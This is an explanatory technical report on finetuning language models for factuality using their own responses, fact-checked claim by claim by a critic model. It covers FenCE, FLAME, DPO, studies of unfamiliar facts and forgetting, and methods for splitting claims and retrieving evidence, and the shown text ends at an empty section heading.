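# Training language models for factuality on their own fact-checked responses

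## What the method does and the concepts it uses

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and some of what it writes is false. For example, a biography may give the right profession and the wrong birthplace in the same sentence. Developers can reduce these errors by finetuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned). In this method, the model being trained, called the generator, writes the responses used as training examples. A second model, called the critic, checks each statement in those responses against retrieved documents. Developers then correct or delete the false statements and finetune the generator on the revised responses. After training, the generator answers without the critic or retrieved documents.

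*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, presents the fullest published example, FenCE. Strictly, FenCE is the name of their critic, but it also refers to the training recipe around it.

### Factual hallucination and unfaithfulness

Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of error. A factual hallucination is a false or made-up statement about the world. Unfaithfulness is a mismatch between a response and a document that the user supplied. In an example of unfaithfulness from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the agency rejected it. A checker can catch that error by comparing the summary with the article, but has to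 find a source to check a biography that a model wrote from memory.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) further divides factual hallucinations into factual contradiction, where a claim conflicts with verifiable facts, and factual fabrication, where nothing establishes the claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports two errors that illustrate the difference, both from biographies written by the search-based system Perplexity AI. One biography dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. Another said that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which his Wikipedia page does not mention. The donations may well have happened, but a checker that uses only Wikipedia cannot determine whether they did.

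The difference between "unsupported" and "false" also affects how researchers label answers. Suppose a model is asked when Mary Wollstonecraft was born and replies "1759, in London", while the reference answer is just "1759". Under a strict faithfulness criterion the reply is a hallucination, because the reference does not mention London. Under a factual correctness criterion it passes, because she was born there. The reply "1759, in Paris" would fail both. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalized the two criteria and tested automated labelers on 900 answers that a human had judged for factual correctness. For most pairings of labeler and answer-generating model, the labeler agreed more closely with the human when prompted to assess factual correctness than when prompted to assess faithfulness.

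*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treats factuality as a separate matter. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The broader usage, which would count it as one, is more convenient for training on fact-checked responses, because a critic with current documents would reject the Tokyo answer whatever its origin.

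The method aims to reduce factual hallucination, but its critic tests a kind of faithfulness by comparing each statement with documents returned by a search. The quality of those documents therefore limits how accurate the critic's verdicts can be.

### Parametric knowledge

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Storing a fact and recalling it turn out to be separable. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually produce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions about it correctly, two in each direction. (A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail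 when asked which band first played there.)

GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing intermediate text before the answer). The gap between popular and obscure facts often exceeded 25% in recall but was a few percentage points in encoding. Smaller models encode less, and the FenCE experiments used small ones (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion), so some of these models' errors must come from facts they never stored.

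Xie and colleagues aim to use finetuning to help the generator make better use of what it saw in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, rather than to teach it new facts. The generator has trouble with lesser-known facts, which are true facts that it did not learn well in pretraining. Which facts count as lesser-known depends on the model, so a fact that an 8-billion-parameter model learned poorly may be one that a frontier model learned well.

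### Claims and factual precision

A claim is a short statement, taken from a response, that a checker can judge on its own. Many papers call it an atomic fact. Min and colleagues argued for this unit because sentences are too coarse. In their 2023 data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% contained both supported and unsupported pieces.

Take this response to a request for a biography:

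> Mary Wollstonecraft was an English writer, born in London in 1759. She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, published in 1792, and *Frankenstein*. She married William Godwin in 1795 and died in Paris.

The example contains ten claims. Seven are correct: that Wollstonecraft was English and a writer, her birthplace, her birth year, her authorship of the *Vindication*, its publication date, and her marriage to Godwin. The other three are wrong. Her daughter Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, the wedding took place in 1797, and Wollstonecraft died in London. A checker that passed or failed whole sentences would pass only the first of the example's three sentences and reject the correct claims in the other two.

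Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that the critic judges supported. With *S* supported claims out of *T*,

$$P = \frac{S}{T} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

FActScore, the metric that Min and colleagues built on this idea, is the average of *P* over the prompts that the model answers. A claim counts as supported if a stated knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia, supports it. They chose this definition over truth because sources conflict and users differ over which ones to trust. They also gave every claim equal weight, so a wrong wedding year lowers the score of Wollstonecraft's biography as much as wrongly crediting her with *Frankenstein*.

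Precision does not measure how much information a response contains. Deleting the three false claims raises *P* from 0.7 to 1.0. Deleting five of the true ones as well leaves *P* at 1.0, though the reader now has two facts instead of seven. The average also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the biography requests in the 2023 tests, which presumably helped its score of 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, almost never declined and scored 42.5%. Precision therefore needs to be paired with coverage, the amount of checkable and supported information in a response. The simplest measure of coverage is the count *S*.

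### Supervised finetuning and direct preference optimization

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate target responses. For each prompt, training raises the probability that the model assigns to every token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This applies to true and false claims alike, so if the Wollstonecraft biography were a target, the model would learn the wrong wedding year along with the right birth year. SFT also makes no use of bad responses, except to exclude them from the targets.

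Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use them. Its data are preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the model by minimizing a loss built from one quantity, the log ratio $h$ of a response:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

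The loss compares the log ratios of the two responses in each pair and averages over all $N$ pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$.
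- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. Usually this is the model that SFT produced.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each log ratio measures how far the model has moved from the reference on one response. At the start the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log ratio is +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then 1, and the loss has fallen to about 0.31.

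The formula simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to earn high reward while staying close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this training problem, in which the best model's probabilities equal the reference's multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log ratio above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term therefore cancels, leaving the loss. A developer can then train on a fixed set of pairs without using a reward model or sampling new responses during training.

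Two properties of the DPO loss matter for factuality. First, it depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Second, the preference applies to the whole response. If a biography with seven supported claims out of ten is preferred to one with five out of ten, DPO favors all of the preferred text, including its three unsupported claims. One way to address this is to correct the preferred response before training.

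### The six steps

With these terms in hand, the procedure is short to state:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the generator.
2. Split each response into claims, usually by prompting a language model to do it.
3. Judge each claim with the critic, which reads retrieved documents and decides whether they support it. In some designs, FenCE's among them, the critic also writes a critique, an explanation of its verdict.
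4. Correct each false claim, or remove it from the response.
5. Score the original and revised responses by factual precision.
6. Finetune the generator on the results, by SFT on high-scoring responses, by DPO on pairs with different scores, or by one and then the other.

The data are self-generated because the generator being trained writes the responses, rather than humans or a stronger model. However, some information added in step 4 may come from outside the generator. In FenCE, the generator rewrites faulty passages using the critic's explanations, so a corrected date may have come from a search result. "Critique-filtered" means that the critic's verdicts determine which claims stay in the training text and which responses rank highest. A response with three errors can be repaired rather than discarded.

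Human fact-checkers could in principle do the critic's job, but the number of responses makes this slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites about nine minutes of professional work to check one generated biography, and about $2,000 to check 505. The paper's biography training set had ten responses for each of 296 people. At those rates, checking all 2,960 responses would take some 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000. Much of that work would have to be repeated for another generator, because a different model writes different responses and makes different mistakes.

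Automated checking is cheap enough to repeat but far from perfect. The automatic version of FActScore came within 2% of the human score, but that score is a model's average over many responses, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. This doesn't happen when each verdict triggers an edit. Liu and colleagues provide more recent figures for single verdicts. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, judging without source documents, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound items) of 81.6% on factual contradictions and 82.0% on fabrications. The contradiction test cost about a fifth of a cent per item. A critic that reads retrieved evidence has more information, so these figures don't directly estimate its performance.

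### How the method developed

The parts of the pipeline appeared separately over about two years. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws, and the larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. Later that year, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) added outside evidence by revising finished text to agree with search results, without training the generator. In 2023, FactTune (Tian and colleagues) made checking part of training. It scored sampled responses automatically and ran DPO on the resulting pairs, but it corrected nothing, so the best example could be no better than the generator's best attempt. In the same month, *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checked and corrected responses sentence by sentence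 as the model wrote them, and also used each corrected response as the preferred one in a DPO pair against the original. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended factuality training from single tasks to general instruction following. FenCE, first released in 2024 and published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in 2025, combined correction with scoring and trained a separate critic to do both. It also removed false claims whose corrections would have been lesser-known facts. The first independent test of the wider family came in October 2026, when *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five methods, including FLAME but not FenCE, and could not reproduce any of the five in full.

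## Why train on the model's own responses

The method starts with responses sampled from the generator, and later steps have to find and fix their errors. It does not finetune the model on text that is already accurate, such as Wikipedia articles or answers by human experts, because even a true statement can be a harmful training target if the model does not already know it.

### The knowledge-boundary argument

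Suppose an SFT example pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the target "Hubbard County". If the model stored this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to recall the fact when asked. If it did not, training can still lower the loss in two ways. The model can memorize this one answer, which takes many passes over the data, and it can learn the more general pattern of answering questions of this form with a definite place name. That pattern applies to every similar question, so the finetuned model also gives plausible answers for towns whose locations it never learned.

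A response sampled from the model consists mostly of facts the model can already recall. Training on it can teach the model the form of a good answer without requiring it to learn new facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, turned this argument into a framework they call knowledge-aligned SFT. They split each target response into claims and set aside any claim that the prompt supplies. A training example is knowledge-aligned if the base model (the model before finetuning) knows every remaining claim. The base model must also know any facts that the response needs but doesn't state, such as the fact that a haiku has three lines.

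Developers can't directly observe what a model has learned, so they have to approximate it. One way is to replace the human answer with a sample from the model, on the assumption that the sample reflects what the model has learned. The other is to keep the human answer, estimate which of its claims the model has learned, and delete the rest. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the second method and reports that removing unfamiliar knowledge makes models more truthful but less helpful.

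### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the best-known test of the argument. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts. For each prompt they took the greedy answer (the one made by choosing the most probable token at every step) and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

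- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer was correct with all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer was correct with some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer was never correct, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown: no answer was correct. This category held 36% of the questions.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. A higher share gave lower accuracy on new test questions, but the size of the effect depended on how long training lasted. The model fitted the Known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had fitted few of the Unknown examples, and deleting them beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had fitted all of them, and they did clear damage. A linear regression described the pattern well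 ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted. For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has fitted only the Known half and 36.4% when it has fitted both halves.

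Training on Unknown examples made the model worse at recalling even facts it had known well. When the training set contained only Unknown examples, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% after early stopping and 55.8% after full training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions not in the training set, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

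However, with early stopping, training on MaybeKnown examples gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples, the facts the model knew best. This is mildly encouraging for self-generated data, because random sampling produces facts that the model recalls only some of the time.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed that finetuning on a fact can do harm even if the fact appeared in the pretraining data. In simulations with small models whose pretraining covered every fact, finetuning on the facts that appeared most often in pretraining gave about 10% better results than finetuning on the rarest.

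They then ran a controlled test on real language models, using questions about countries, sports and occupations. All the training answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the two training sets differed only in how famous the subjects were. For example, one set had a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the other had the same question about the much more obscure Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model could not score by repeating those three. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on famous subjects, 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and 20.1% without finetuning.

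Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap by a shortcut. A model can answer a question about someone's occupation by recalling facts about that person, or by ignoring the name and producing a common occupation. When the model has stored the fact weakly, the shortcut lowers the training loss more than recall does. They proved a version of this for a transformer with a single layer, where the strength of a stored fact, its salience, is

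$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation (such as occupation) and $a$ the answer. $\phi$ gives the vector that represents a token, and $W_V$ is the weight matrix that stores the facts. The model answers wrongly once its attention to the subject falls to $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant. Finetuning on facts with low salience shifts attention away from the subject and toward the wording of the question, for every subject at once. The model gets facts with low salience wrong first, although $W_V$ still contains them. The larger models behaved the same way. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters attended less to subjects' names after training on obscure people and places, and the gap in accuracy was wider when the test included less famous subjects.

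In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that finetuning teaches a model one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. This guess is the distribution of answers that best fits the unfamiliar training examples when the model ignores the question. They tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, and in the second they were all B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

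In a further experiment with trivia questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's replies did not depend on familiarity. A developer can therefore influence how a model responds to questions beyond its knowledge by changing a small part of the training data.

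All three experiments used short questions with a single answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes the earlier literature in general for this and for mixing different types of knowledge. The method in this report trains on long responses, for which there is less evidence.

### Forgetting, and self-distillation as a remedy

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute much of the harm to forgetting. They finetuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it had known well. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained without the Unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

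To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and the countries they belonged to. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. The identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale, and partly realistic names had an effect in between. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones when their internal representations overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the vectors for the two names.

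They also argue that this counts against a purely behavioral explanation, in which finetuning teaches a habit of answering regardless of knowledge. Both kinds of name train that habit equally, but only the realistic names did serious damage. This argument is not conclusive, because a habit learned on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not carry over to ordinary questions. Better evidence is that the model's internal representations of real places drifted about twice as far when it learned realistic names as when it learned such strings.

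The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different questions. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model had answered correctly before finetuning, whereas the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe occurs on questions the model could never answer.

If the harm comes from forgetting, a developer could keep unfamiliar facts in the training data and protect the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, which adds a second term to the training loss:

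$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda D$$

Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, $D$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the "teacher", and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The teacher was copied after one pass over the known facts, when the model had learned the question format but no new facts. With this term, accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

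A simpler remedy is to update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the rest. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on facts the model had known fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Another language model judged the quality of the responses. Self-distillation did not reduce it, but attention-only training scored about 3 points lower than standard SFT.

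In self-distillation, according to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher may be the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with different input, such as a worked demonstration in its prompt. Training on sampled responses is closely related and limits drift through the choice of data, since the model already gives the target texts a fairly high probability. Neither approach corrects errors that the model made before finetuning, because both keep it close to its earlier behavior.

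### Varying only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues studied the question in long responses and ordinary instruction data. They took human answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, and estimated which claims the base model, Qwen3-4B, knew by asking it about each claim in several ways. They made three versions of the training set. Each version answered the same 1,777 prompts and refused the same 302, and only the mix of known and unknown claims in the answers changed. The table shows the resulting models' results on 500 prompts about varied subjects (WildHalu) and 500 requests for biographies. The percentages exclude refusals.

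| Known claims in training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Training only on known claims gave the most accurate model on both tests. Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship, but here precision hardly changed between 0% and 50% known claims, and the whole gain came between 50% and 100%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, removing only some of the unfamiliar claims from a dataset may bring little benefit.

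Much of the gain came from refusals. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, although all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which refusals become the main response to unfamiliar topics in the training data once the answers contain nothing unfamiliar. The biographies that this model did write averaged slightly more supported claims (9.4, against 8.8 for the 50% version), but it had presumably declined the harder names.

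The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the training answers in the 0% version were shorter (12.6 claims on average, against 16.5) because unknown claims were scarcer. The experiment is still the most direct test of the argument on realistic data.

### How FLAME builds its training set

Lin and colleagues designed FLAME after a pilot study that compared finetuning a model on its own text with finetuning it on more accurate text that drew on outside knowledge. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people using a retrieval system, then write a second set from memory. On a separate test set, the model's FActScore was 55.4% with retrieval and 39.1% without. But it scored only 35.7% after finetuning on the biographies written with retrieval, compared with 37.9% after finetuning on those written from memory.

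That difference is small for a test on 183 people, but DPO widened it. The score dropped to 23.5% when the preferred biographies came from the retrieval system and the rejected ones from memory, but rose to 41.6% when both came from memory and were ranked by FActScore. SFT on the model's own biographies did not beat the original 39.1%, so using the model's own text only limited the harm of finetuning. The score improved only when Lin and colleagues also selected among the samples.

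General instruction data also includes many prompts that don't call for facts, so FLAME builds its SFT set from two sources. A language model first classifies each of 3,200 Open Assistant instructions as fact-seeking or not. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" is fact-seeking, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" is not. For each fact-seeking instruction, the pretrained model writes ten responses, which replace the human answer. Because this model has not yet learned to follow instructions, FLAME prompts it with the five most similar instructions in the set and their human answers as examples. For all other instructions, FLAME keeps the human answer, since human answers teach instruction-following better and carry less risk of introducing unfamiliar facts.

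Becker and colleagues point out a drawback of this replacement. A human answer may contain facts that the model knows but did not happen to write in its samples, and those facts disappear from the training set.

### Why the model's own responses need filtering

Becker and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the assumption that a model writes what it knows. First, its samples contain hallucinations. Asked for the year of Mary Wollstonecraft's wedding, a model might write 1795 in one response and 1801 in the next because it is guessing. Second, a model can hold false beliefs. It might write 1795 every time, in which case the claim is within its "knowledge" but still wrong. Repeated sampling can expose guessing but not a consistent false belief, which takes outside evidence to detect.

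A mathematical property of SFT also suggests that unfiltered samples can't do much good. If $y$ is a response sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$ for prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

The left side is the average direction in which SFT on such samples would first move the weights. It is zero because the updates toward different responses cancel out. With a limited number of samples they don't cancel exactly, and repeated passes make the model memorize the particular responses in the set, including their errors. FLAME's samples carry some signal, because the model wrote them with examples in its prompt and then learns to respond that way without the examples. But that signal doesn't favor true claims over false ones.

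Recent work on reinforcement learning shows that models learn their own errors. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on knowledge questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning that preceded correct answers, then tested the models on them with multiple-choice questions. Training raised the rate at which the models chose these false statements by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for similar statements that had earned no reward. It made little difference whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. However, picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. SFT also raises the probability of whatever a response contains, so it probably has a similar effect, though this experiment did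 not test it.

In Becker and colleagues' own comparison, FLAME's data design did not improve on plain human answers, but adding a check against Wikipedia (their Evidence Rewrite method) helped. The most direct evidence on filtering comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which compares training on Wikipedia-based text with training on the model's own text, using equal amounts of text per example, for three models and three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms). Training on a random selection of claims from the model's own text produced a more factual model than training on Wikipedia in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, and training only on those claims that a reference document supported did so in all nine. For biographies by Mistral 7B, factual precision was 54.9% after training on Wikipedia, 53.4% with the random selection and 69.5% with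 the filter.

Filtering with a probe instead of the document check worked even better. The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. It raised Mistral's precision on biographies to 76.6%, and it matched or beat the document check in every combination, even though it let more false claims into the training data. This supports the knowledge-boundary argument, because whether the model internally represents a claim as true seems to matter, along with whether the claim is true. But the probe still depends on outside evidence, since the experimenters trained it on the document check's verdicts.

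These gains came with drawbacks. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 11, partly because the training examples were short. After training with either filter, the model also declined more than a quarter of the requests.

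## How to split responses into claims and judge them

To filter or correct a response, a developer needs a verdict on every claim in it. A splitter divides the response into claims, a search finds evidence, and a critic checks the claims against that evidence. The verdicts determine which text the generator learns from, so mistakes in any of these steps end up in its training data.

### What FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore extract

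Splitters are usually prompted language models, and many pipelines take theirs from an evaluation metric. FActScore breaks text into atomic facts and treats all of them as checkable. Amatya and colleagues consider its extraction method too specific to biographies to use on other subjects. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) covers other subjects and adds two stages after extraction. The first rewrites claims to resolve vague references, and the second drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) leaves out the relevance check, which its designers found also removed many checkable claims. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and its splitter uses the neighboring sentences to resolve references during extraction.

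The biography of Mary Wollstonecraft quoted earlier shows why a claim should name the person it is about. The biography's last sentence begins "She married William Godwin", and a splitter given only this sentence may return the claim "She died in Paris". A search for those words finds nothing about Wollstonecraft, so the critic either rejects the claim for lack of evidence or accepts it because some other woman died in Paris.

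When current models extract claims from a response, they distort claims less often than they leave out needed context. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

Uncheckable sentences cause a different error. Suppose the biography also included the sentence "Her courage still inspires readers today". If the splitter treats this as a factual claim, the critic must judge something that no document can confirm or refute. The critic finds no support, so the response's score drops and the pipeline may delete a harmless sentence.

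VeriScore is designed to skip such sentences but sometimes fails to. In examples from Amatya and colleagues, it extracted bare song titles from a list of singles as separate claims, and counted both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as supported facts about the same person. Counting such non-claims and duplicates as supported raises a response's factual precision without adding information. The splitter is also unstable, since two runs on the same responses returned identical lists of claims less than half the time.

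### How much information one claim should hold

Splitting a response into small claims makes it easier to locate errors precisely, but a small claim can lose the conditions that make it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, which splits text into subject–relation–object triples, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as one of its claims. A critic that finds a figure including the overseas departments could reject that claim. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so if the year were wrong, the correct population would also be marked unsupported.

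TriQua stores the main statement as a triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The critic checks them together but marks which part is wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the average error of TriQua's automatic precision scores, measured against human scores, was 4–10% smaller than VeriScore's, depending on the model. The improvement is modest, but a pipeline that corrects text could also use the marks to change a date and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

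Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared splitters by how well they helped a critic classify six sets of inputs, which ranged from single sentences to whole responses:

| Splitter | Claims per input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| DyDecomp, 70B model | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 8.3 | 69.6% |
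| New prompt, 405B model | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| New prompt, trained 8B model | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Balanced accuracy again weighs supported and unsupported inputs equally. DyDecomp, an earlier method that learns when to split, used a different critic from the others.

The extremes did worst. On the sentence sets, a sentence passed only if all its claims passed, so each extra claim gave the critic another chance to wrongly reject a true sentence. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence split into 2 claims passes 90% of the time, and one split into 11 passes 57%. Training pipelines that act on each claim separately avoid this compounding, but each extra claim still needs another search and another verdict. Many of the extra claims are also worthless. Human raters found that FActScore's claims nearly always overlapped, and some were trivial, such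 as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Splitting responses too little hides errors. When DyDecomp split long responses from Microsoft Copilot, its critic correctly identified 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that searching on a long, partly false claim is less likely to find the evidence against the false part.

### Training a splitter

The best result in the table came from a splitter that Magomere and colleagues trained themselves. They first had Llama 3.1 405B write about 13,700 example splits and finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The model works through four steps for each sentence: find the checkable content, resolve references, note relations such as cause or time, and write the claims. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for satisfying a checklist of claim quality, and for helping the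 critic. The reward for helping the critic was

$$r = 1 - (\bar p - \ell)^2$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 if humans labeled the sentence supported and 0 if not, and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the critic's probabilities that the claims are supported. For example, suppose one half of a sentence is true and the other half is false. If the splitter separates the halves and the critic gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $\bar p$ is 0.3 and the reward is 0.91. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole and the critic gives it 0.6, the reward is 0.64.

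This reward favors useful splits in principle, but on its own it taught the model to split less. The number of claims per sentence fell from 2.0 to 1.5 on one test set. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT responses unlike the training data, the model did worse than the untrained model. Adding the example splits and the checklist recovered most of the loss on FELM.

The trained splitter's performance also depended on the critic. With a critic it had not trained with, it beat an untrained splitter on four of the six sets and did worse on the other two. The overall gain over VeriScore's prompt was about 2 points, so a good prompt is a reasonable place to start. For FenCE, Xie and colleagues prompt Llama 3 70B to split responses.

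### Gathering evidence

FenCE retrieves evidence from three sources. Llama 3 70B writes a search query for each claim, and the pipeline downloads the five pages Bing returns and splits them into passages. The model also lists likely Wikipedia titles, and for each title the pipeline fetches the three closest pages from an offline copy of Wikipedia. Finally, the model lists the people, places or things in the claim, and the pipeline looks them up in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. A smaller model ranks all the passages by similarity to the claim, and the critic receives the top five.

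The sources complement each other. For the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born on November 29, 1977, the Knowledge Graph returned a short list of facts, Wikipedia a long paragraph, and the web search an encyclopedia entry. All three gave his birth year as 1976.

Using only one source greatly reduces coverage. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article, passages from the article supported only two-fifths of the claims that a web search had supported.

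### The three verdicts

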